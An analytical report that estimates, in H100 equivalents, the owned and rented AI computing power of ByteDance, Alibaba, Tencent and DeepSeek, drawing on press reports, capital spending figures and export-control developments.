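### Nvidia chips bought up to April 2025

The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought roughly 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Omdia put Microsoft at 485,000 and Meta at about 224,000, so ByteDance appears to have bought slightly more than Meta.

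Comparing the Chinese total of 230,000 chips with Meta's chip count is misleading. TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* points out that the Chinese total includes the H20, the only Hopper chip Nvidia could freely sell in China that year. If all 230,000 were H20s, they would equal about 34,000 H100 equivalents, whereas Meta could buy H100s themselves.

TechRadar also describes the chips as ordered, while Fortune describes them as purchased. The number is plausible for deliveries, since Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about 1 million chips to all of China in 2024. ByteDance's share would be 23%.

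ByteDance's purchases before 2024 are harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's figures for the A100, A800 and H800 add up to about 217,000 H100e across China. If ByteDance also bought 23% of these, it got about 50,000 H100e from some 100,000 chips. These older purchases would be more useful for training than the 230,000 chips it bought in 2024.

In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 chips before the US government could restrict their sale. They asked Nvidia to deliver about 1 million, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. One source valued the orders at more than $12 billion. Nvidia shipped several billion dollars' worth before the April licence requirement stopped deliveries. Two sources described ByteDance as among the most aggressive buyers.

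Some later accounts described the requested chips as a stockpile the companies already held. Klotz wrote in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* that the three companies had accumulated around 1 million H20s, but Nikkei's source said that deliveries fell short of that number. The Information reported an even larger figure, at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, but this also counted orders and included other Chinese buyers.

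If about 1 million of China's 1.5 million H20s arrived in 2024, roughly 500,000 arrived in 2025. ByteDance might have received between a quarter and a half of those, or 125,000 to 250,000 chips. Even the upper figure adds only 37,000 H100e.

### The 100 billion yuan stockpile

In April 2025 the Chinese business outlet Caijing reported that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips and had sold some to its rivals. ByteDance called the report "untrue" (Chen, *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*). Caijing also reported that ByteDance offers less than 10% of its computing power for sale through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. If so, it keeps more than 90% for its own products and research.

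The $13.7 billion stockpile figure is too high to describe H20s alone. The rush orders averaged about $12,000 per chip, and at that price the stockpile would contain 1.14 million H20s. That is three quarters of all the H20s China bought, and more than the three largest internet companies together requested in the rush.

Even if ByteDance had held the 230,000 chips in Omdia's count and also received every H20 that reached China in 2025, it would still have had only about 730,000 chips, worth $8.8 billion.

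Caijing may have included older Nvidia chips, or valued complete servers, which cost more than the chips inside them. It may also have counted orders that Nvidia never filled. The figure could also be wrong, as ByteDance says, so the 100 billion yuan is not a reliable basis for estimating the number of chips. If the whole sum had bought H20s, they would amount to about 171,000 H100e, a large amount, but much less than the price suggests.

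### Spending and spending plans

Reports of ByteDance's spending rose quickly between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of them describe money it had not yet spent.

| Reported | Amount | What it covers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | About 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) | AI infrastructure in 2025 | Reported as spent |
| December 2025 | 85 billion yuan ($12 billion) | Nvidia chips in 2025 | Reported as spent, but doubtful |
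| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | Capital spending in 2026, including 85 billion yuan for AI processors | Plan |
| December 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Nvidia H200s in 2026 | Plan that depended on approval |
| May 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Capital spending in 2026 | Revised plan |
| May and August 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Capital spending in 2026 | Under consideration |
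| August 2026 | $100 billion | Capital spending in 2027 | Discussed, if business conditions stay good |

Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, relaying the South China Morning Post, gives 85 billion yuan as ByteDance's spending on Nvidia chips in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, gives the same figure as the company's budget for all AI processors in 2026. Both could be right by coincidence, but someone may have attached the number to the wrong year.

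The 2025 version is hard to believe if it refers to chips delivered in China. All Chinese buyers together would have paid $6 billion for about 500,000 H20s at $12,000 each, half of the $12 billion that ByteDance alone supposedly spent. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and very little afterwards. The figure would make more sense if it included rent for Nvidia machines abroad. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in January that ByteDance planned to spend $7 billion on such rentals that year.

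According to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*, ByteDance's planned 2026 spending rose to over 200 billion yuan partly because of the cost of memory chips. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance also gave a larger share of the budget to Chinese AI chips. Its computing power may therefore not grow by the same 25% as its budget.

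Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering spending up to $70 billion, more than double its 2025 total. That would be more than triple the 150 billion yuan in the earlier report, so the two outlets probably used different figures for 2025. ByteDance was still considering the increase in August, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). By then, banks had offered it more than $30 billion for a loan it had launched at $20 billion. ByteDance seems able to raise the money but has difficulty finding enough advanced chips to spend it on.

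### The H200s that ByteDance planned to buy

ByteDance's planned $14 billion purchase of H200s would have added at most about 520,000 chips to its holdings, at $27,000 per chip. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the order would have exceeded the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk counts for all of China's legal foreign purchases up to early 2026. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* gives a lower price of about $20,000, at which the same budget would have bought 700,000.

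The Standard, citing the Financial Times, expected a much smaller purchase of 20,000 chips for about $400 million, or 3% of the supposed H200 budget, if governments approved the sales. American licences may also have ruled out the full plan, because they reportedly allow no more than 75,000 H200s per customer, according to King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). That would limit ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to 225,000 between them, well below the 400,000 or more that Beijing reportedly approved.

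No public count exists of H200s delivered to ByteDance. ChinaTalk treated the orders as pending in April 2026, and eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* described shipments as still stalled in June. The estimate below therefore includes none of these chips. Delivery of the full licensed quantity would add 75,000 H100e.

### Huawei, Cambricon and ByteDance's own chip

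ByteDance has bought Huawei chips for years, but the number it holds is very uncertain. Reuters reported in September 2024 that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs that year and had received fewer than 30,000 by July. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, 30,000 of these chips equal about 10,000 H100e, and 100,000 equal about 34,000.

A single site in Inner Mongolia could hold several times as much. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the campus, run by the data-centre company VNET, has Ascend 910Cs equivalent to 123,000 H100s. It lists ByteDance as both owner and user of the chips, but marks both entries "speculative". Epoch AI inferred the site's computing power from satellite images of the buildings and their cooling equipment, and from assumptions about the chips inside.

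Reaching 123,000 H100e would take about 160,000 Ascend 910Cs, a quarter of ChinaTalk's national count. That is possible for a buyer of ByteDance's size, but it would leave far fewer for Huawei's many state customers. If the halls contain H20s or ordinary servers, the true figure is much lower.

ByteDance also buys from Cambricon and has begun to use smaller Chinese suppliers. Liu and Cao, in *As ByteDance spends billions on AI*, identify Iluvatar CoreX as the most likely of these to benefit. SMM, a metals-market news service, reported in June in *ByteDance ramps up procurement of domestic chips* (2026) that ByteDance was discussing an order of at least 50,000 Iluvatar chips, mainly for inference. gentic.news, a less reliable outlet, relayed a South China Morning Post report that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands.

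Iluvatar had shipped only about 53,000 AI chips by June 2025, so an order of 50,000 would be very large for the company. It would matter much less to ByteDance, adding about 9,000 H100e at the rate ChinaTalk uses.

ByteDance has been designing two AI chips with the American company Broadcom and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware, and expected to introduce them in 2026. eWeek describes custom chips for inference, so ByteDance would still depend on other suppliers for training. The new American rules may delay ByteDance's chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, says TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is steering them towards much older manufacturing processes. No production numbers are public, so the estimate counts none of ByteDance's own chips.

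AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance is moving part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. It plans to spend more on its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance has not decided how much to move because it is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the remote-access rule. Chinese chipmakers also can't produce enough to meet demand.

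Epoch AI's cost estimates suggest that money moved from Nvidia to Huawei would buy less than half as much rated performance. Epoch puts the capital cost of the Inner Mongolia campus at $8.4 billion, or about $68,000 per H100e, compared with about $31,000 per H100e for a Malaysian campus that it thinks contains Nvidia chips. Both estimates include the buildings and come from models rather than invoices.

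### Rented chips and overseas sites

The Information reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use in the United States. The partnership then grew rapidly in Southeast Asia. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis called ByteDance Oracle's largest GPU customer in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*. They expected the companies' largest joint cluster, in the Singapore and Johor area, to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year.

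They also identified ByteDance as by far the largest customer of DayOne, a data-centre developer in the region, measured by the power it had committed to use. Oracle came second. DayOne's main AI campus is therefore the best available clue to how much ByteDance rents.

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) follows the campus through satellite and drone images and company disclosures:

| Date | Power for computing equipment | Estimated computing power |
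| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 50 megawatts | 34,000 H100e |
| January 2026 | 240 megawatts | 282,000 H100e |
| October 2026 | 473 megawatts | 584,000 H100e |

Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown and does not name a user. The October figure is partly a forecast, because Epoch AI assumed in April that the last four buildings would take six months to finish and fill. ByteDance may also use some of its space for ordinary servers. ByteDance's share of the campus's estimated AI computing power could be as high as all of it, and half seems a reasonable minimum because ByteDance is the main customer and Oracle relies on it.

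If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, or about $17,500 to $26,000 a year, the reported $7 billion rental plan would pay for 270,000 to 400,000 of them for a full year. The Johor campus reached 282,000 H100e around the end of that year, which is within this range. The comparison is rough because the rent is an assumption and ByteDance may not have spent the full amount.

The chips in a more recent deal are easier to count, but the deal may not be complete. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which would provide about 90,000 H100e. Aolani would own and operate the machines, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia considered the arrangement legal. ByteDance was also considering a further 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

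The hardware in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was operating only about $100 million worth at the time. It isn't clear who would pay for the expansion or how much Aolani has installed. The full cluster would be about 120 times the November rule's licensing threshold.

In Brazil, ByteDance plans to supply the equipment itself. New Energy Events' *TikTok, Omnia, and Casa dos Ventos to invest US$9.8 billion* describes a 200-megawatt data centre at the port of Pecém, with $7 billion to $8 billion of equipment from ByteDance and operations starting in 2027. w.media's *ByteDance begins construction of US$ 38.44 billion data center in Brazil* (2026) gives a much higher cost, but it also mentions a possible expansion to almost 1 gigawatt, about five times the original capacity. Five times the original equipment budget would be $35 billion to $40 billion, so the $38.44 billion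 probably covers the full expansion.

KrASIA's *Why TikTok is building a massive data center in Brazil* puts the initial power demand at 300 megawatts, perhaps because that figure includes cooling and other needs. None of this adds to ByteDance's holdings in 2026. ByteDance would also need an American licence to put its own advanced Nvidia chips in Brazil. The Decoder also lists projects in Thailand ($25 billion) and Finland ($1.2 billion), but these too are investment figures without a chip count.

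Data-centre capacity inside China is an equally poor guide to ByteDance's AI computing power. SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about 20% of China's more than 24 gigawatts of capacity and leases most of that share, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). That share is about 4.8 gigawatts, which at 1.4 kilowatts per H100 would run about 3.4 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's total for the whole country. Much of ByteDance's space must therefore hold ordinary servers, or chips far slower than the H100.

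### An estimate of ByteDance's computing power

This estimate includes owned chips from purchases reported up to June 2026 and rented chips that ByteDance may have been using in October 2026.

| | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Owned** | | | |
| A100s, A800s and H800s | 33,000 | 76,000 | 15% to 35% of China's legal purchases |
| H20s bought in 2024 | 34,000 | 34,000 | Omdia's 230,000 chips, all H20s and all delivered |
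| H20s bought in 2025 | 19,000 | 37,000 | A quarter to half of about 500,000 |
| Huawei | 10,000 | 157,000 | From 30,000 Ascend 910Bs to 100,000 plus the whole Inner Mongolia campus |
| Cambricon and Iluvatar | 8,000 | 31,000 | 10% to 50% of Cambricon's chips; 20,000 to 50,000 from Iluvatar |
| **Total owned** | **104,000** | **335,000** | |
| **Rented** | | | |
| DayOne campus in Johor | 292,000 | 584,000 | Half to all of the campus |
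| Aolani Cloud | 0 | 90,000 | None or all of the cluster installed |
| Oracle in the United States and other sites | 20,000 | 150,000 | A guess, without a published count |
| **Total rented** | **312,000** | **824,000** | |

ByteDance owns more than it rents only if its owned chips are near the top of their estimated range and its rented chips are near the bottom of theirs. The top of the rented range is probably too high, because it would be about four fifths of the roughly 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese customers, leaving little for Alibaba, Tencent and everyone else. It is also above King's minimum for the whole country, 670,000 H100e.

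The owned total is a less useful measure of how many people ByteDance can serve. The company's 355,000 to 480,000 H20s count as only 53,000 to 72,000 H100e, but their combined memory speed matches that of roughly 420,000 to 570,000 H100s. Memory speed matters for serving users of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, which Tom's Hardware describes as China's most popular.

Purchases of Chinese chips during 2026 could considerably raise the total ByteDance owns. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for the Inner Mongolia campus, every $10 billion spent on similar sites would add about 150,000 H100e. ByteDance's revised plan was to spend about $30 billion that year, but no published figure shows how much of that went to Huawei or how many chips arrived. The table also leaves out smuggled chips, whose buyers are unknown.

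## Alibaba and Tencent: cloud companies that also back their own chips

Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies, so they disclose more than ByteDance, but mostly about revenue and spending. Neither publishes a count of its AI chips. Both also rent chips to other companies through their clouds, so even an accurate count would not show how much computing power goes to the laboratories that build their own models, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan (called Hy in recent versions).

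Each company also backs a Chinese chip designer. Alibaba owns T-Head, one of the country's largest makers of AI chips by number shipped, while Tencent has invested in Enflame, a much smaller company.

### Nvidia chips in China

Tencent's Nvidia chips are easier to estimate than Alibaba's. Omdia counted about 230,000 Hopper chips for Tencent in 2024, or 34,000 H100e if they were all H20s. At $12,000 each, they would have cost about 20 billion yuan. ServerNews' *Tencent мгновенно озолотится, сдав в аренду свои GPU* (2026) puts Tencent's capital spending that year at 77 billion yuan. The chips would have been about a quarter of that, so the count is plausible.

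Caijing reported, according to Chen, that Tencent paid about 2 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 for more chips, mainly H20s, from ByteDance's stockpile. ByteDance denied the report. At the same price of $12,000, that sum would buy about 23,000 chips, or 3,400 H100e, and fewer if ByteDance charged a markup. The purchase would have added only a tenth to the number of H20s Tencent had bought the year before. Caijing reported that Alibaba bought some too, but gave no amount.

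Both companies also rushed to buy H20 chips in early 2025, but no public figure shows how many each received. Tencent's buying then slowed. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 was 12.98 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). Tencent's managers said the company had enough chips for its own needs but that the shortage limited cloud sales to outside customers, according to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*.

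| Tencent's Nvidia chips in China | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100s, A800s and H800s | 22,000 | 54,000 | 10% to 25% of China's legal purchases |
| H20s bought in 2024 | 34,000 | 34,000 | Omdia's 230,000 chips, all H20s and all delivered |
| H20s bought from Nvidia in 2025 | 7,000 | 22,000 | 10% to 30% of about 500,000 |
| H20s bought from ByteDance | 0 | 3,000 | None or all of the reported purchase |
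| **Total** | **63,000** | **113,000** | |

The range for the older chips is the weakest part of this estimate. It assumes that Tencent's share of purchases before 2024 was similar to its share in 2024, or somewhat lower.

There is too little evidence to estimate how many Nvidia chips Alibaba holds. Nvidia legally delivered about 1 million chips to China in 2024, and Omdia's figures for ByteDance and Tencent account for 460,000 of them. Alibaba and all other Chinese buyers received the remaining 540,000, equal to about 81,000 H100e. Alibaba's supply of Nvidia chips could easily be as large as Tencent's, since its cloud business is bigger, but that is a guess. ChinaTalk also mentions an Alibaba order for AMD's MI308X chips that was still pending in April 2026.

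Alibaba's capital spending exceeded 118 billion yuan ($18 billion) in the two quarters that ended in September 2026, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Alibaba attributed the growth in spending partly to more expensive chip components and to larger purchases of ordinary processors for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Its spending can therefore rise much faster than its stock of AI chips.

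Huxiu's *平头哥独立上市，阿里图什么？* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, more than twice the number of H20s that probably reached China in all of 2025. IDC must be counting other Nvidia products too, perhaps weaker cards. Some of these chips probably went to Alibaba and Tencent, but they can't be converted into H100e without knowing which chip models they were.

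### T-Head and its customers

T-Head, which Alibaba founded in 2018, designs the Zhenwu series of AI chips, along with ordinary processors and chips for storage and networking. ChinaTalk's count of 470,000 AI chips, or 70,500 H100e, matches the deliveries Alibaba reported up to February 2026. Huxiu put the total at 560,000 by April, which would be 84,000 H100e at the same conversion rate.

IDC's figures suggest slower growth. DoNews' *平头哥单独赴港IPO，阿里要分拆出千亿巨头？* (2026) reports that IDC counted 133,000 T-Head chips shipped in the first half of 2026. If 90,000 of those shipped between February and April, only 43,000 shipped in the other three months. Deliveries may have been that uneven, or Alibaba and IDC may count differently. By IDC's count, T-Head had 7% of the Chinese market, behind Huawei's 28% but ahead of every other Chinese designer.

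ChinaTalk rates a T-Head chip at 0.15 H100e, the same as an H20. A test published by Alibaba Cloud suggests that this is too generous for training. It compared the two chips on UniAD, a self-driving model, using servers with 16 Zhenwu 810Es or eight H20s. DoNews gives the results:

| Servers used | Zhenwu (samples per second) | H20 (samples per second) | Speed of one Zhenwu chip relative to one H20 |
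| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3.2 | 1.9 | 85% |
| Eight | 15.0 | 13.3 | 56% |

Going from one server to eight made the H20s seven times as fast but the Zhenwu chips only 4.6 times as fast. The Zhenwu system evidently lost more time exchanging data between servers, and training a large language model takes far more than eight. Alibaba charges 15% less for 16 Zhenwu chips than for eight H20s, so each sample still cost about a quarter less on the Zhenwu chips, even with eight servers. These results come from a single test of a fairly small model, published by the company that sells the chips.

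T-Head's newer chips may do better. Alibaba Cloud now rents out groups of 64 linked Zhenwu M890s, which run very large models, including Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. T-Head says its next chip, the V900, is three times as fast as the M890 and can work in clusters of up to 500,000. 凤凰网 reports that Alibaba expects mass production in the first quarter of 2027.

Most of T-Head's chips go to Alibaba Cloud, according to DoNews, so Alibaba probably owns between half and nearly all of the 84,000 H100e. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in March 2026 that more than 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud's business served outside customers. If that share applied to all 560,000 chips, fewer than 224,000 of them, or 34,000 H100e, would be left for Alibaba's own shops, apps and models.

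By August 2026, T-Head's chips had more than 650 outside customers, who mostly rent them through Alibaba Cloud. The customers include carmakers, internet companies, and state bodies such as the power company State Grid and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A chip that State Grid rents from Alibaba still counts as a private holding.

Ownership is less clear at state telecom sites. In September 2025 state television showed T-Head chips at a China Unicom data centre. Unicom may have bought the machines, or Alibaba Cloud may have placed its own there. There is no public figure for the total number of T-Head chips at such sites.

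T-Head applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong in September 2026 and is to remain an Alibaba subsidiary. Its prospectus should show how much of its revenue comes from the rest of Alibaba. For now, Huxiu notes, Alibaba reports T-Head and its cloud business as one segment, which hides the sales between them.

### Tencent's Chinese suppliers

Tencent has no chip unit on T-Head's scale. Enflame had shipped about 80,000 AI chips by mid-2025, equal to roughly 15,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count. Even if Tencent had bought all of them, they would have added less than half as much rated computing power as its H20 purchases in 2024.

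Huawei is Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026. AsiaOne reports that Huawei will probably keep that position in 2027, though Tencent may also spend more on Enflame. There is no public figure for how many of Huawei's Ascend chips Tencent has bought.

The number could be large. Tencent's capital spending reached 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice its total for 2025, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). If Tencent put a quarter of its nine-month spending into sites as costly as the Inner Mongolia campus, which Epoch AI estimates at $68,000 per H100e, it would have added about 90,000 H100e, roughly as much as all its Nvidia chips in China. The one-quarter share is only an illustration, because Tencent doesn't say how much it spends on Chinese AI chips.

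Tencent's managers say these chips are good enough for inference. In Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, says Chinese chips run small, efficient models such as Hy4 flash well and produce far more tokens than the company expected a year earlier. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, is less confident about training and says restrictions on advanced chips could delay the company's next model.

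### Nvidia chips abroad

Tencent's largest known source of advanced Nvidia-class computing is outside China. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent would rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for $7 billion over five years. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), the deal is Tencent's largest foreign lease, and about 30% of the price was due upfront.

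Neither company has named the chip model. The deal works out at $1.60 per chip per hour, which *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) puts at 43% below the usual price for an H100. That points towards H100s or H200s, since the newer Blackwells normally cost more to rent. But a customer that signs for five years and pays $2.1 billion in advance can expect a discount, so the chips could be Blackwells. The lease would provide 100,000 H100e if the chips are H100s or H200s, and about 250,000 if they are Blackwells.

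Tencent has at least two other foreign suppliers. ServerNews has reported that the Japanese company Datasection would provide it with tens of thousands of Blackwell B200s and B300s. If that means 20,000 to 40,000 chips, they equal 50,000 to 100,000 H100e. A smaller deal through the British cloud company Nscale gives Tencent 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, or about 15,000 H100e at the usual Blackwell rate. ByteDance is also an Nscale customer, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources.

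Together the three deals total 165,000 to 365,000 H100e. Even the low end is more than the highest estimate of Tencent's Nvidia chips in China. These are contracted amounts, though, and Tencent may not yet be using all of the chips.

Tencent's accounts suggest it has signed other large contracts. Its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was minus 69.1 billion yuan, and 东方财富网 reports that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power. Those payments must have been 86 billion yuan ($13 billion), about six times the upfront part of the Oracle deal. Tencent included large advance payments in its operating cash flow, separately from capital spending, which suggests that at least some of the money went on rent or other services rather than equipment it owns. The foreign share is unknown because Tencent may have used some of the money to reserve Chinese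 computing capacity.

The November 2026 rule threatens all three foreign deals. Nscale's 6,000 chips are about 20 times the licensing threshold if they are in one data centre. Even if Oracle divided its 100,000 chips evenly among ten unconnected sites, each site would still have at least 13 times the threshold.

Before the rule, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. AsiaOne reports that the company may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and most of it if it loses all access to Nvidia. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, 30 billion yuan would pay for about 145,000 H100e at a site like the Malaysian campus. If half the money went to sites like the one in Inner Mongolia, the total would fall to about 106,000. Tencent would lose about a quarter of the rated performance, and probably a larger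 share of the performance it could use for training.

Less is known about Alibaba's foreign capacity. AsiaOne reports that Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad, but gives no amount. Like Tencent, Alibaba is moving part of the money to Chinese chips. KrASIA reported in 2025 that Alibaba ran data centres in 13 countries outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Many of these sites probably contain ordinary cloud servers. Because Nvidia and its resellers need a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign sites, Alibaba probably rents most of its newer Nvidia capacity from other owners.

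| Estimated computing power | Alibaba (H100e) | Tencent (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia chips owned in China | No reliable figure | 63,000 to 113,000 |
| Chips from the designer it backs | 42,000 to 84,000 (T-Head, April 2026) | At most 15,000 (Enflame, mid-2025) |
| Huawei and other Chinese chips | No reliable figure | No reliable figure, but possibly as much as its Nvidia chips |
| Contracted abroad | No reliable figure | 165,000 to 365,000 |

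### Alibaba's 20-gigawatt target

Alibaba's plans are better documented than its current computing power. It aimed to have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, over four fifths of SemiAnalysis's estimate for all of China today. Twenty gigawatts could power about 14 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, but much of the capacity would go to ordinary servers and to Chinese chips that need more electricity for the same work.

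On 19 November 2026 Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower the target and cut capital spending because computing policies had changed in many regions. He did not give a new target. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that he also promised to invest more actively in Chinese computing power and its supply chain.

Wu also expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the following year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) describes limited supply under the American rule until T-Head's next chips reach large-scale production in 2027 and 2028. Wu expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). That depends on T-Head finding a manufacturer with enough capacity.

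### How much reaches Qwen and Hunyuan

Alibaba and Tencent use their chips for much more than building models, including renting them to customers, choosing advertisements, running AI features in shopping and messaging apps, and answering chatbot requests. Comparing all of Alibaba's chips with those of a laboratory such as DeepSeek would therefore make Alibaba's Qwen team look much better supplied than it is.

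Neither company has published the share of its computing power that goes to its model developers. Lau came closest in August 2026, when he said that Tencent was giving a "significant part" of its new computing power to its own models and apps. ServerNews reports that he turned down offers from other companies of over 30% more than Tencent had paid for the capacity a few months before.

Apps take a large part of that share. Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million users, or up to about 10 million tokens per user. Its agents read and write long documents many times during a task. Tencent attributes its advance payments to WorkBuddy's inference needs, Hunyuan's training and demand from cloud customers, but does not say how much of the money is for each.

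Alibaba's accounts give a rough upper limit on Qwen's computing power. Alibaba reports its model laboratory and Qwen apps as one segment, which had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an operating loss of 10.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The segment's costs were therefore about 14.9 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion. If all of that had been spent on computing at $2 per H100-hour, it would have paid for about 500,000 H100s running throughout the quarter. The true figure must be much lower, because the costs also include salaries and marketing, and 凤凰网 reports that serving users of the Qwen app was one of the main reasons for the larger loss. The limit also assumes that Alibaba charges the segment roughly market prices for computing.

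The cloud segment's accounts show that Alibaba itself is a substantial customer. The segment's revenue grew by 53% to 61 billion yuan, while its revenue from outside customers grew by 64%. Unless sales to the rest of Alibaba fell, they must have been at least 6.9 billion yuan, or 11% of the total. They probably did not fall, since 饶 says that training and inference for Alibaba's AI laboratory contributed to the segment's growth. But the 11% also covers Alibaba's online shops, so Qwen alone may account for less.

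The laboratories' share probably varies widely by type of chip. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, and Wu said the best of them would go first to Alibaba's own models and to close partners. Qwen may therefore get much more than 40% of the newest chips, even if outside customers use over 60% of the older ones.

At Tencent, the foreign chips matter most for training. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) describes the Oracle lease as capacity for training next-generation models. If Tencent loses that capacity, WeChat and its other products in China can keep running on H20s and Ascends, but Hunyuan's developers could lose most of their best hardware.

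## DeepSeek: a small stock, heavily studied

DeepSeek seems to have far fewer chips than ByteDance or Tencent, but it has published more about how it uses them, including two papers that describe particular clusters in detail. The best-known outside estimate, from January 2025, implies about 60,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 28,000 H100e. There is no comparable public estimate for 2026.

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. The two still share chips, so some of the computing power usually credited to DeepSeek goes to trading.

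### What DeepSeek has disclosed

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the A100 cluster, which has about 1,250 servers with eight chips each. The builders saved money by plugging the chips into standard slots instead of buying Nvidia's complete DGX servers, whose chips exchange data over fast direct links. In DeepSeek's tests, each chip ran at about 83% of the speed of one in a DGX server, and a server cost 60% as much. At the usual conversion rate, the 10,000 A100s equal about 3,200 H100e, or 2,600 after allowing for the slower speed. The paper doesn't show how many of the chips are still running in 2026.

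The second cluster is newer and smaller. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would have cost $5.6 million, which the press often treated as the whole cost of the model.

The training figure is plausible, though some people have doubted it. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, so that stage needed about 3.3 trillion trillion operations. Spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for it, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is 17% of the H800's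 rated 8-bit speed, which a well-run cluster can manage, so DeepSeek didn't need a hidden cluster to train V3 in the stated time.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, also eleven times as many as V3, and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. V3's design is therefore enough to explain the difference in chip-hours.

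The disclosed chip-hours cover only the final training of V3. DeepSeek says they exclude earlier research and trial runs. They apparently also exclude the training of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose output V3 learned from. Neither paper gives the total number of chips that answer users' requests. The two disclosed clusters together equal about 5,200 H100e, so DeepSeek had at least that much computing power at the time.

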